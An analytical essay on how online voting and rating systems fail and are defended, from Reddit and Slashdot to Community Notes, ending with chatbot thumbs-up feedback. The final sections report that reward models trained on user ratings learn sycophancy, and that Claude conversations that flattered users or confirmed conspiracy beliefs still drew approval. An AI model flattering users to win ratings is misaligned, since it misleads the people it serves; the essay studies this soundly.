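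Graham's own site, Hacker News, is weak evidence for his principle. Daily visitors had grown from about 1,600 to 22,000 in two years, yet he thought the front page was still roughly as good as at the start. He wasn't sure why. Perhaps only the more thoughtful users bothered to submit and vote on links, or perhaps the front page itself showed newcomers what belonged there. The site also banned kitten pictures and political diatribes, and its editors removed empty rants, so it can't show what happens without such measures. Graham did think the typical comment might have got somewhat worse, and he feared dumb jokes most.

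Reddit is a better test because it removed little except spam in its early years. *Evolution of Reddit* (Singer, Flöck and colleagues, 2014) analysed almost 60 million posts from 2008 to 2012. It sorted the 100 most common sources, which accounted for 69 per cent of all posts, into types such as images, video and text. Images' share of votes rose from about 16 per cent at the beginning of 2008 to about 85 per cent at the end of 2012. Meanwhile, links to the blog host Blogspot fell from 7.68 per cent of posts in mid-2008 to 0.83 per cent.

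People were also posting more images, but that doesn't fully explain the change. At the end of 2012, posts were split almost evenly between text and media of all kinds, so images made up at most about half of them. Yet images collected 85 per cent of the votes, so the average image must have drawn at least five times as many votes as the average other post.

In late 2012, text posts hosted on Reddit itself got only about 8 per cent of votes but half of all comments. People evidently still wanted to discuss things at length. If the site had ranked posts by comments, its front page would have looked very different.

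Singer and colleagues suggest that images got so many votes because they take less time and thought to judge, and that users hunting for votes then posted more of them, but they say they can't confirm this. They didn't measure how long people took to judge a post, and other things changed during those five years. The image host Imgur, which its founder built for Reddit users, made pictures much easier to post. The site also grew enormously, and the newcomers may have liked pictures more than the early users did, which would be a simpler kind of voter drift. Or people may have voted for pictures because they enjoyed them more. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to vary how long a post takes to judge without changing how much readers like it. The figures fit Graham's principle well, and Glenski and colleagues' logs support the step about voting without reading, but the evidence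 that ease of judgement caused the change is still circumstantial.

### When nearly everything gets top marks

A rating can also lose its value because nearly everyone gives the same one. In September 2009, when YouTube viewers rated videos from one to five stars, YouTube's *Five Stars Dominate Ratings* reported that the overwhelming majority of videos had five stars. The AppsLab's *What's the Best Way to Collect Ratings?* (2009) describes one star as a very distant second, with two, three and four hardly used. In YouTube's view, great videos prompt people to act and anything less leaves them indifferent, so the stars served as a seal of approval.

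In 2010 YouTube replaced its five-star ratings with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This lost little information, because viewers were already using five stars as a thumbs-up and one star as a thumbs-down. But neither system captured the opinions of people who watched a video, found it mediocre and moved on.

Online marketplaces have a different problem because their buyers know a low rating can hurt the seller. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found in *Reputation Inflation* that buyers' average ratings of sellers had risen substantially over time in five marketplaces. The data covered more than ten years, according to INFORMS's *Five-Star Rating?* (2022).

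Filippas and colleagues explain rising ratings as a spiral. Suppose most sellers average 4.8 stars. A fairly satisfied buyer might think four stars is fair, but four stars would now make the seller look bad to future customers. The buyer doesn't want to harm the seller, so they give five. This raises the average slightly, and four stars looks even worse to the next buyer.

Ratings could also rise because sellers got better. Filippas and Horton's *Reputation in the Long-Run*, an earlier version of the work, attributed at least 35 to 45 per cent of the increase at one marketplace to lower standards. Greater buyer satisfaction explained some of the rest. The marketplace also provided a test when it introduced a new kind of feedback. Raters were candid while it was private, but scores began to inflate when it suddenly became public.

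Inflated ratings can still be useful, because when almost every rating is positive, a few bad ones can be very informative. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model of rating behaviour to eBay data and calculated that after 25 transactions, ratings would correctly identify a seller's type more than 95 per cent of the time. But this result comes from a model, and it concerns sellers who collect many ratings. A video or comment with only three ratings, all perfect, is hard to distinguish from most of its rivals.

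### What authors do after a bad rating

Votes are also supposed to teach authors what a community wants. Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) tested this in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, using about 140 million votes on 42 million comments from four sites: CNN, Breitbart (politics), IGN (gaming) and Allkpop (Korean entertainment).

Bad writers get more bad ratings, so the researchers couldn't just compare authors with good and bad ratings. Instead, they trained a model to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its words alone, and used the prediction as a measure of quality. They then paired authors who had similar records and whose comments were equally good by this measure but had been rated very differently. This gave 35,640 pairs on CNN. The researchers compared each author's next three comments with the one used for the pairing.

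The quality of authors' writing fell after a bad rating but showed no consistent change after a good one. Badly rated authors also posted about 30 per cent more often than before, compared with 20 per cent more for well rated authors, while those who got no votes posted about 15 per cent less. Downvotes made up a larger share of the votes authors gave others in the week after a bad rating than in the week before. Given these effects, Cheng and colleagues suggest that ignoring bad comments might work better than downvoting them.

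Readers also treated these authors differently. On CNN, the share of upvotes on an author's later comments in the same thread was 48 percentage points lower than the model predicted from their wording. Part of that gap may reflect errors in the model, but the gap suggests that a bad reputation can form within a single discussion.

The study's weak point is its measure of quality. When ten people each rated a sample of 171 comments without knowing who wrote them, the model's scores explained only about a quarter of the variation in their judgements. The actual votes explained 12 per cent, which is a reason not to treat votes as a measure of quality. A comment counted as badly rated if it landed in the bottom quarter for its site, so on Breitbart, where 94 per cent of all votes were upvotes, a comment with 95 per cent approval could count as bad. Two authors matched on vocabulary and history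 may also still differ in temper. Cheng and colleagues did find that the effects carried over to other threads, so quarrels within one thread can't be the whole explanation. The study is good evidence that downvotes don't reliably improve anyone's writing, and somewhat weaker evidence that they make it worse.

Even if votes don't make individual authors any better, feedback can change what a community produces by changing who stays. *Home Is Where the Up-Votes Are* (2014) found that Reddit users who got more replies in a community were more likely to take part there again. Some authors also adapt on purpose. Graham had seen people post the same link to Reddit and Hacker News, with an angry version for one and a subdued version for the other, and he noted that writers were already producing articles to draw traffic from particular voting sites.

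### What each problem needs

Herding happens only when voters can see earlier votes, either as a number or through the order of the page. A site that hides the number but still sorts by votes will keep sending most of its readers to the items that took an early lead.

When voting is optional, a small, unrepresentative group can determine the rating. This was enough to skew YouTube's star ratings, even though viewers had no particular reason to protect the videos' creators. Readers can also vote on headlines alone, but only if the site lets them vote before opening the article.

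Content that takes little time to read or view has an advantage when a site lets people choose what to vote on and counts a vote after a glance the same as a vote after an hour's reading. Such content can dominate the front page for a day without any change in what people post. It can dominate a site for years only if producers also notice what wins and post more of it, or newcomers bring more of it to the site.

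Reputation inflation occurs only when raters know that a low rating will hurt someone and care about it. Private feedback weakened that motive in the marketplace Filippas and Horton studied. The behaviour Cheng and colleagues found occurs only when authors see their own ratings, resent the bad ones and can vote themselves.

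## Which defences worked on the voting sites?

The voting sites tried to protect their rankings by changing who could vote, what people could see, which votes counted, what they measured, or how they combined the votes. They rarely published tests of these defences, so much of the evidence comes from outside researchers using the sites' records.

### Rationing votes

Slashdot, a technology news site, rationed votes before Digg existed. Paid editors chose the stories, and users' votes ranked only the comments. Each comment had a score from −1 to +5. It normally started at +1, or at 0 if the author was anonymous, and readers could hide everything below a score of their choice. Moving a comment up or down by one used up a moderation point. The site gave these points only to users with high "karma", which reflected their record there. Those users received five points at a time and had three days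 to use them.

Slashdot users also checked each other's votes, a process the site called meta-moderation. They looked at a comment, a vote on it and the reason the voter had picked from a list, such as "Insightful" or "Troll", and marked the vote as fair or unfair. Slashdot used these marks to remove bad moderators from the pool and give good ones more points.

Lampe and Resnick (2004), in *Slash(dot) and Burn*, analysed two months of Slashdot's logs from 2003, in which 24,069 people cast 293,608 votes. Apart from paid staff, nobody cast more than 164 votes in that time, whereas one of the Digg Patriots averaged almost that many a day. Meta-moderators agreed with 92 per cent of the votes they checked, though with only 77 per cent of the downvotes. They disagreed more often than not with only 453 moderators, about 2 per cent.

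These figures show that most votes followed the community's norms, but not that those norms favoured the best comments, because the people checking the votes came from the same community. Lampe and Resnick also didn't test the system against an organised attack. Still, a vote seller would have needed many accounts with good records, and each would have supplied only five votes at a time.

The main drawback was delay. More than 40 per cent of the comments that reached +4 took longer than 174 minutes to get there, and by then half of a typical discussion was over. Most comments (72 per cent) got no votes. Moderators voted on 59 per cent of comments from the first fifth of a discussion and 7 per cent of those from the last fifth. Late comments may have been worse, but those that got a vote also waited much longer for it (a median of 288 minutes, against 22 for early ones), which suggests that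 fewer moderators were looking.

Mistakes often went uncorrected too. When at least two-thirds of meta-moderators thought a downvote unfair, another moderator reversed it only 40 per cent of the time. The rate was 57 per cent for comments at +4 but 25 per cent for comments at −1, so correction was least likely for the low-scored comments, where it mattered most. Lampe and Resnick suggested giving moderators a view that would highlight each new comment until enough moderators had seen it. If they all left the score alone, the software could treat that as agreement with it.

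### Counting votes through a web of trust

Karma takes time to earn, but a patient attacker can earn it on many accounts. Computer scientists call the use of many fake identities a Sybil attack. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) describes SumUp, a system designed to limit how much an attacker gains from such an attack. SumUp relies on links of trust between users, on the assumption that attackers struggle to get real people to link to their fake accounts.

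The system starts from a trusted user, the vote collector, and counts a vote only if it can trace a path of trust links from the collector to the voter. Each link can carry a limited number of votes. Suppose an attacker runs 1,000 accounts, but honest users have created only three links to them. Every path to these accounts must cross one of those three links, which Tran and colleagues call attack edges. If each link can carry one vote, at most three of the attacker's votes will count.

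The same limit would also block honest votes, because a collector who trusts ten people could never receive more than ten votes. SumUp therefore gives extra capacity to links near the collector. It hands out a limited number of tickets, starting with the collector's own links and working outwards, and each link can carry one vote plus one more for each ticket it has. Links too far away to get tickets can still carry one vote each. The software adjusts the number of tickets to the number of honest voters, which is usually small. On Digg, 99 per cent of popular stories had fewer than 4,000 votes, a number equal to 1 per cent of active users.

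SumUp guarantees, with high probability, that an attacker gets no more than about one vote per attack edge, however many accounts he creates. More exactly, the expected number of bogus votes per attack edge approaches one as the network grows, if the number of honest voters grows in proportion to the number of users raised to some power below 1. When Tran and colleagues simulated attacks on real social networks, including YouTube's, the average stayed close to one, and SumUp still counted over 90 per cent of honest votes. An earlier method, SybilLimit, let in about 30 bogus votes per attack edge.

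The guarantee holds only "with high probability" because an attack edge might be near the collector. In the worst case simulated, one of the collector's four links led to the attacker, who got 800 votes counted when only 400 honest people had voted. SumUp then relied on the collector to report bogus votes. After one report the attacker's total fell to 97, and after 22 rounds it reached zero.

Tran and colleagues also ran SumUp on Digg's records up to September 2008, with Kevin Rose as the collector. For about 800 of the 137,480 stories that had reached the front page, it counted less than half of the votes cast before promotion. They inspected 30 of these stories by hand and found signs of an attack on 15. In ten cases, more than 30 per cent of the voters had registered on the day the story was submitted. The signs were more blatant for five stories elsewhere in the data, each of which had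 a voter linked to about 30 similarly named accounts, all created that same day.

Nothing was obviously wrong with the other 15 stories in the sample. Some may have been well-hidden attacks, since paid promoters often pushed ordinary or even good articles. Others may have appealed to newcomers whom nobody followed yet, and SumUp would have discarded their votes. SumUp looks useful for flagging stories to investigate, but this test is too weak to show that it could have been used to choose the stories on Digg's front page. The test also used old votes, so vote sellers had no chance to adapt to the system.

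SumUp would have done little about User/Submitter, which paid real Digg users who were each entitled to a vote. It would also have done little about the Digg Patriots, because SumUp depends on attackers having few links, and the Patriots' deals with "mutuals" would have given them plenty. SumUp also limits votes by link rather than by person, so a user trusted by several others could gain votes by opening extra accounts.

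### Hiding the score

Reddit has used secrecy against both herding and cheating. In 2013 it let each community's moderators hide the scores of new comments for up to a day. People then voted without seeing how others had voted, although they could still sort comments by score.

Tausczik and Cupani (2020), in *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*, studied 226 communities for programmers and data scientists. Only 34 hid scores, typically for an hour. They paired each of these with a community that showed scores and was similar in size, age, number of moderators and other features. With hidden scores, 80 per cent of posts got at least one reply, against 71 per cent with visible scores. Posts also got more replies with links to other sources (1.07 on average, against 0.92) and more replies that moderators deleted or that scored zero or less (0.16 against 0.10).

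Posts in communities with hidden scores attracted fewer blocks of program code (0.14 against 0.24). Tausczik and Cupani suggest that visible scores discourage people from joining in but reward those who make an effort. They had also expected hidden scores to draw attention away from the earliest comments and so produce longer debates, but found little or no evidence of this.

Moderators chose whether to hide scores, so the two groups may have differed in ways the matching missed. The study also measured replies rather than votes, because Reddit doesn't reveal when people vote, so it doesn't show whether hiding a score prevents the herding that Muchnik and colleagues found. The setting probably reduces herding somewhat, but an hour is short, and the page order still influences voters.

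To confuse the owners of voting bots, Reddit disguised its vote counts by adding fake downvotes. As a result, popular posts drifted towards showing that 55 per cent of voters liked them, however many really did, which made Reddit look very negative. In 2014 the site stopped showing separate upvote and downvote counts and showed only the percentage of upvotes for each post. According to The Daily Dot's *Why Reddit users hate the site’s new voting system*, some volunteer moderators complained that they had used the counts to spot spam. Others pointed out that a post with one upvote and a post with 20 would now both show 100 per cent. Chad Birch of Reddit replied that accurate numbers would make it trivial to work out many of the site's defences against cheating.

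### Taking votes back

Reddit also removes votes that it considers fake. In July 2026 it said that its automated systems were revoking close to two million inauthentic votes and catching about 25,000 spam posts and comments every day, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. Language models now look for suspicious behaviour from the moment someone creates an account. Reddit reported that users saw 20 per cent less spam. Engadget describes this as a drop from the last three months of 2025 to the first three of 2026, while Social Media Today describes it as a drop from a year earlier.

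Catching two million fake votes a day shows that there is a lot of attempted cheating. But the figure doesn't include the fake votes that Reddit missed, and it could rise because detection improved or because more people cheated. How quickly Reddit revokes a vote also matters, because a fake upvote that lasts an hour may already have brought a new post the audience it needed.

Outside tests of this kind of enforcement are rare. In an earlier test reported by Vice, researchers ran 50 fake accounts in a Reddit community about computer security, and its moderators identified only 20. They had less success in the much busier world news section, but the researchers could still push a post from 70 points down to 30. They recommended downvoting as soon as possible after a post appeared. The test measured what volunteer moderators could see, and Reddit's own systems have changed a great deal since.

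The reward for cheating has grown because chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini draw on Reddit. Marketers now plant posts and comments there, hoping a chatbot will repeat them as genuine opinion, as The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) describes.

### Leaving out a surge

On Steam, Valve's online shop for computer games, the angriest voters are often real customers. Only people with recorded playtime on a game can review it, according to Valve's *User Reviews*. This rule makes fake accounts less useful. Each reviewer either recommends the game or doesn't, and Steam shows one score for the past 30 days and another for the game's whole life.

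A "review bomb" is a surge of negative reviews, often about something other than the game. Gamereactor reports that the older Metro games got one after their publisher agreed to sell the next game in the series only through a rival shop. Suppose a game has 10,000 reviews, 90 per cent of them positive, and normally gets 300 a month. If 2,000 people post negative reviews in one week, its lifetime score falls to 75 per cent and its 30-day score to about 12 per cent. The 30-day score recovers once the surge is a month old, but the lifetime score stays lower for much longer.

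In March 2019 Valve began excluding such surges from a game's score if it judged them off-topic, meaning unrelated to whether future buyers would enjoy the game. Software finds unusual clusters of reviews, and a team of people investigates them (Rock Paper Shotgun, *Valve to remove "off topic" review bombs from Steam user scores*). If the team judges a cluster off-topic, Valve tells the developer and removes every review from that period from the score. The reviews stay on the page, and users can choose to see a score that includes them (GamesIndustry.biz, *Steam removes "off-topic review bombs" from overall game review scores*).

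This rule also drops honest reviews from the same period. PC Gamer's *Valve takes steps against Steam review bombs* reports that Valve said it couldn't read every review, and that it expected the loss to have little effect on the overall score because review bombs tend to be short. That's reasonable for an old game with thousands of reviews, but less so for a game in its first week, when most reviews might fall within the excluded period.

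Deciding what counts as off-topic is harder, because a customer might reasonably care how a publisher treats its customers even if the game is fine. Game Developer (2019) called it unclear how well Valve would identify off-topic reviews. The rule is more open than Digg's secret adjustments, because anyone can read the excluded reviews and judge whether Valve was right to exclude them.

### From clicks to satisfaction

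A count can measure the wrong thing even when nobody has manipulated it. YouTube's recommendations once relied heavily on clicks. In a post about its recommendation system, YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan who searches for highlights of a Wimbledon match and keeps clicking on videos that turn out to show people in their bedrooms talking about it. Each of these videos gets a click even though it disappoints the fan.

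In 2012 YouTube added watch time to its recommendation system, so that a video watched for 20 minutes would count for more than one watched for a few seconds. Views immediately fell by 20 per cent. That fits YouTube's belief that many clicks had been wasted, although views would also fall if the system started recommending longer videos.

Watch time caused distortions of its own. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that critics inside and outside YouTube thought the measure rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. YouTube also came to accept that people can spend hours on videos they later regret watching.

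YouTube therefore began asking viewers in surveys to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Since few people answer surveys, it trained a model to predict everyone else's ratings, much as a reward model predicts thumbs. YouTube checks the model's predictions against survey answers held out of training. This shows how well the model predicts the ratings of people who answer surveys, but people who never answer may feel differently.

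Satisfaction was also a poor guide when a video's audience consisted of fans. Bergen and Shaw cite Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy. Its five latest videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Viewers can also organise against a video, as they did in December 2018, when large numbers disliked YouTube's review of the year to protest against the company's policies.

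YouTube concedes in its post that someone may be very satisfied with a video that claims the Earth is flat. For news and health information, the company now has trained evaluators judge videos using published guidelines. It trains software on their judgements, and the software's output can override viewers' feedback. After YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos in 2019, Americans spent 70 per cent less time watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they didn't subscribe to. The figure shows that the demotion had a large effect, but not that the evaluators chose the right videos. YouTube also reports that demoting tabloid-style videos raised total watch time by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months.

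YouTube never found a single measure to replace clicks. It now says it aims for long-term viewer satisfaction, but according to Search Engine Journal, click rates and watch time still mattered alongside surveys in 2025.

### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Digg tried to favour stories with a diverse set of voters, but kept its method secret. Community Notes, on the social network X, applies a similar idea more systematically. It began in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter, and went global as Community Notes in November 2022, according to *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025). Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X uses bridging-based ranking, which shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, regardless of its total number of approvals.

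The core of the algorithm is a model of how each person will rate each note:

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall mean, iᵤ is the rater's leniency, iₙ is the note's quality, and fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The model predicts a higher rating when the two viewpoints have the same sign, because their product is positive, and a lower one when the signs differ. The software finds the numbers that best fit all the ratings, without being given anyone's politics, and people who keep agreeing with each other end up with similar viewpoints. A note's score is iₙ, the approval left over once the model has accounted for lenient raters and shared viewpoints.

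In a simplified example, 80 raters lean left (fᵤ = −1) and 20 lean right (fᵤ = +1). They're all equally lenient, so iᵤ is zero, and the overall mean is 0.5. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0.

| | Left-leaning approvals | Right-leaning approvals | Total | Quality iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 74 | 0 |
| Note B | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 60 | 0.1 |

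For note A, the model has to match an average rating of 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right, so 0.5 + iₙ − fₙ = 0.9 and 0.5 + iₙ + fₙ = 0.1. Adding the equations gives iₙ = 0, so fₙ = −0.4. The model therefore treats all of note A's popularity as partisan. For note B, both averages are 0.6, so fₙ = 0 and iₙ = 0.1, which ranks it above note A despite having 14 fewer approvals.

In this example, a note's quality is the plain average of the two sides' approval rates, minus the overall mean, so the left gains nothing from having four times as many raters. A one-sided campaign that could have captured Digg's front page would therefore have almost no effect. If 100 more left-leaning accounts approved note A, its total would rise to 174 but its quality only to about 0.03, still below note B's.

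But an attacker would do much better with accounts that appeared to belong to the other side. If 20 extra accounts with a right-leaning record approved note A, the right's approval rate would rise to 55 per cent and the note's quality to about 0.23. If the same accounts rejected note B instead, its quality would fall to −0.05. An attacker could build such a record by rating other notes the way right-leaning users do. This tactic is plausible, since the Digg Patriots were already recruiting allies by their statistics and not their politics.

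*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested the algorithm on simulated raters and notes whose quality the researchers knew. When all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm wrongly held back only about 1 per cent of helpful notes. In a larger simulation with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, it held back more than 40 per cent of helpful notes, whatever the researchers assumed about rater polarisation. Real volunteers rate only a tiny share of the notes, so the second result is probably the better guide, though it still depends on how closely the simulated raters resemble real ones.

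### Notes that few people see

Records from X also show that most notes never appear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that X displayed 10 per cent of 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. Of those displayed, 30 per cent later disappeared as more ratings came in, leaving about 7 per cent of all notes. Some of the rest surely deserved to fail, but others may have been accurate and found too few raters, or raters from only one side.

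The problem is worse in smaller languages. *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (2025) reports that in languages with more than 1,000 notes, an average of 10.9 per cent reached helpful status, though in Polish only 5.8 per cent did. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no helpful notes.

Notes also arrive late. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that helpful notes took a median of 6.2 hours and a mean of 21.7 hours to gain that status after they were written. For misleading posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a first note, and then another 7.2 hours before a note got a verdict. Nearly 88 per cent of the health notes never got one.

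More notes won't help unless more people rate them. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of notes reaching helpful status had been broadly falling since May 2024. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of notes rose by 59 per cent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35 per cent. Together, these figures imply that total ratings grew by only about 3 per cent. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) also finds that volunteers' attention goes mostly to a small share of posts, which leaves many other notes without enough ratings from different sides.

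Bridging defends well against a one-sided crowd. Its caution suits a label that X attaches to someone else's post, but would suit a fast-moving front page much less. Bridging also measures agreement rather than truth, so a correct note will stay hidden if one side refuses to accept it.

### Matching defences to failures

None of these methods deals with every failure, and some work against each other. Rationing votes makes it harder to buy influence but leaves fewer votes for methods like bridging, which need many. Content that is quick to judge has an advantage that is especially hard to remove. Using watch time reduces this advantage, because a long look counts for more than a glance, but it can favour content just for being long.

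| Failure | Defence | Evidence of effect | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few users cast most of the votes | Slashdot's rationed points and checks on voters | Users judged 92% of votes fair | Slow; most comments got no vote |
| One person votes from many accounts | SumUp's limits on trust links | About one bogus vote per attack edge in simulations | Discards some newcomers' votes; misses real people who sell theirs |
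| Bots and paid accounts vote | Reddit's revoking of votes | Nearly two million revoked a day; number missed unknown | Outsiders can't check it |
| Voters follow earlier votes | Reddit's hidden comment scores | More replies; effect on herding unmeasured | Less high-effort content; page order still visible |
| Real users protest about something else | Steam's exclusion of off-topic surges | Keeps the surge out of the score; accuracy unmeasured | Drops honest reviews; Valve decides what is off-topic |
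| Misleading titles win clicks | YouTube's watch time | Views fell by 20% | Rewards viewing that people regret |
| People regret what they watched | YouTube's satisfaction surveys | Measures opinion as well as behaviour | Fans approve of harmful videos; few people answer |
| One side outvotes the other | Community Notes' bridging | Extra votes from one side count for little | Late, and only about 7% of notes appear and stay up |

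## Who rates chatbot answers, and what do their thumbs measure?

Community Notes often has too few ratings to judge a note, but a typical chatbot answer gets none. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examines the logs of a coding assistant that Google built for its own programmers. It covers 372 randomly chosen regular users over nine weeks in the spring of 2025. In about 36,000 turns of conversation, they gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down about 200 times, which is 0.6 per cent of turns, or roughly one rating for every two users.

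Estimates for other products are also low. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite a figure of 1 to 3 per cent of users. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) gives 0.5 to 5 per cent for feedback on chatbots in everyday use.

A small sample can be accurate if it's random, as in a poll of a thousand people, but chatbot ratings aren't a random sample because users decide for themselves whether to rate an answer. According to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, the response rate can be 10 to 30 times as high for some groups of topics as for others. If two topics were equally common and people rated answers on one of them 30 times as often, that topic would supply 97 per cent of the ratings.

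Satisfaction also affects who responds. The same paper simulates biased feedback on a set of answers, 62.5 per cent of which are good, with dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. At that extreme, only about 14 per cent of ratings would be positive. Collecting more ratings in the same way wouldn't bring that figure closer to 62.5 per cent.

Whether happy or unhappy users speak up more seems to depend on how they give feedback. Nam and colleagues also had a language model judge the tone of what the programmers typed after each answer. About 7 per cent of turns were negative and 1 per cent positive, perhaps because users have to complain to get a better answer but don't have to praise a good one. But Anthropic's chatbot Claude gets about four thumbs-ups for every thumbs-down. Google's programmers and Claude's users differ in many ways, so this isn't a clean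 comparison, but it suggests that neither signal should be treated as a measure of how users feel in general.

Thumbs ratings may miss some of the most serious complaints. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes tests in which people had to respond to bad answers. They readily used the thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant ones. But when an answer seemed harmful, or the problem looked technical, some skipped the thumbs and searched the menus for a way to report it, especially if they assumed the thumbs were only for voting. Most still preferred thumbs to the alternatives. One participant thought a five-star scale had "too many shades of gray". YouTube's viewers had similarly ignored the middle of its five-star scale.

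### Four biases in Meta's data

Nie and colleagues built models to predict five signals from users of Meta's AI characters: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, written feedback, and a reply within ten minutes. Only the models for thumbs-ups and replies were reliable enough to use. In a small study, both agreed well with the reward model built on trained annotators' judgements, so thumbs evidently carry some information about quality. But they also found four biases that a model could exploit.

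People often wait until they get a full answer before rating a chatbot. When someone wants help planning a trip, the chatbot may ask about their budget before writing a plan. The person then gives the plan a thumbs-up but leaves the question that made it useful unrated. A reward model trained on such ratings learns to score a wordy answer higher than a clarifying question.

People also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the assistant thanks them or wishes them good night. This habit led to the needless goodbyes that Han and colleagues saw. Nie and colleagues thought it reproduced the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.

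The ratio of positive to negative ratings also varied a lot between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose 95 per cent of ratings were positive for one type and 60 per cent for another. A reward model could then predict ratings fairly well from the type alone. But it would give two answers to the same prompt the same score, so it couldn't be used to choose between them.

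A user's mood carries over from earlier turns, so someone who is already delighted may well give the next answer a thumbs-up even if it's mediocre. The reward models learned this pattern and gave too much weight to signs of satisfaction earlier in the conversation.

Nie and colleagues don't say how large any of these biases was. Their users were chatting with characters for fun, and someone debugging a program may have less reason to give a thumbs-up to a warm goodbye. Still, the team considered the problems serious enough to keep the thumbs model out of reinforcement learning.

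Another of the team's experiments shows that random mistakes are easier to deal with. Three trained annotators each compared the same pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons. When they tested the model against one randomly chosen annotator's verdicts, training hardly seemed to help, and accuracy stayed near 59 per cent. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from about 67 to 71 per cent. It made almost no difference whether the training data contained only unanimous verdicts or one random verdict per pair.

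A single opinion is a poor test of a model, but many single opinions can still be useful for training because random disagreements tend to cancel out. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove biases, though. If users consistently reward friendly endings, more ratings will only reinforce the model's tendency to favor them.

### How flattery can win the count

People may rate some answers both more often and more kindly than others, and these two biases can add to each other. In an invented example, 100,000 people each show an assistant a business plan with a serious flaw. Half get a frank correction and half get flattery. Those who get the bad news are less inclined to rate the answer. A month later, a researcher asks everyone whether the answer served them well.

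| Invented example | Frank correction | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Answers rated | 200 (0.4%) | 500 (1%) |
| Thumbs-ups | 110 (55% of ratings) | 450 (90% of ratings) |
| Thumbs-ups per 1,000 answers | 2.2 | 9 |
| Users who say a month later that it served them well | 80% | 30% |

Flattering answers get 450 of the 560 thumbs-ups, so in an A/B test that counted thumbs-ups per answer, a flattering version would beat a frank one by about four to one. The company could correct for the different response rates by giving both kinds of answer equal weight, but flattery would still win by 90 per cent to 55. Frank answers come out ahead only in the later survey. Even if everybody rated their answer on the spot, flattery might win, because users don't yet know about the flaw at that point.

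Annoyed users might in fact rate more often, but that would hardly help the frank version, since many of the extra ratings would be thumbs-downs.

*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes the general argument behind the last row of the table. A rating at the end of a reply can show whether code ran or an explanation was clear. It can't show whether advice about a marriage led to regret, because that takes days or months to emerge, and companies rarely go back to ask. Thumbs can still be useful for some purposes, since the gap between what pleases and what helps is probably much smaller for a recipe than for advice about a quarrel.

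### What Claude's users approved of

Anthropic has data on what people approve of when the stakes are personal. In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), its researchers looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the government is persecuting them, call their partner "toxic", or write every message they send to a romantic interest. The researchers call this "disempowerment potential" because they usually can't tell from a conversation whether harm followed.

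They began with 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one graded the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. More than 95 per cent of the grades were within one level of a human's, though that's a lenient test on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

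Sharma and colleagues also studied a second set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8 per cent of them. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received thumbs-ups more often than that. The researchers found consistent patterns across subjects, so the result isn't just due to people being happier when they talk about relationships than when they debug code.

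Users may approve of a risky conversation because it gave them what they asked for, such as a good draft of a difficult email, so high approval doesn't prove that they like being misled. The researchers therefore also looked for signs that harm had occurred, and found that approval was again above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs because of Claude. In the December conversations, some users who had come to believe in conspiracies cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most of them still held the belief, so they had no reason to give a thumbs-down.

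Approval was well below average when Claude seemed to have distorted someone's value judgements or actions. But the main evidence of this harm was regret, as when users sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote that "it wasn't me". People who say they regret a conversation will tend to rate it badly, so the low approval partly follows from how the harm was identified. The result does show that thumbs can reflect harm if users notice it in time, but someone who regrets the message a week later may never come back to say so.

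The study can't show how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Perhaps users who confide in Claude rate it kindly whatever it replies. The ratings also applied to whole conversations, so a thumbs-up might have been for a useful reply near the start rather than the flattery that followed.

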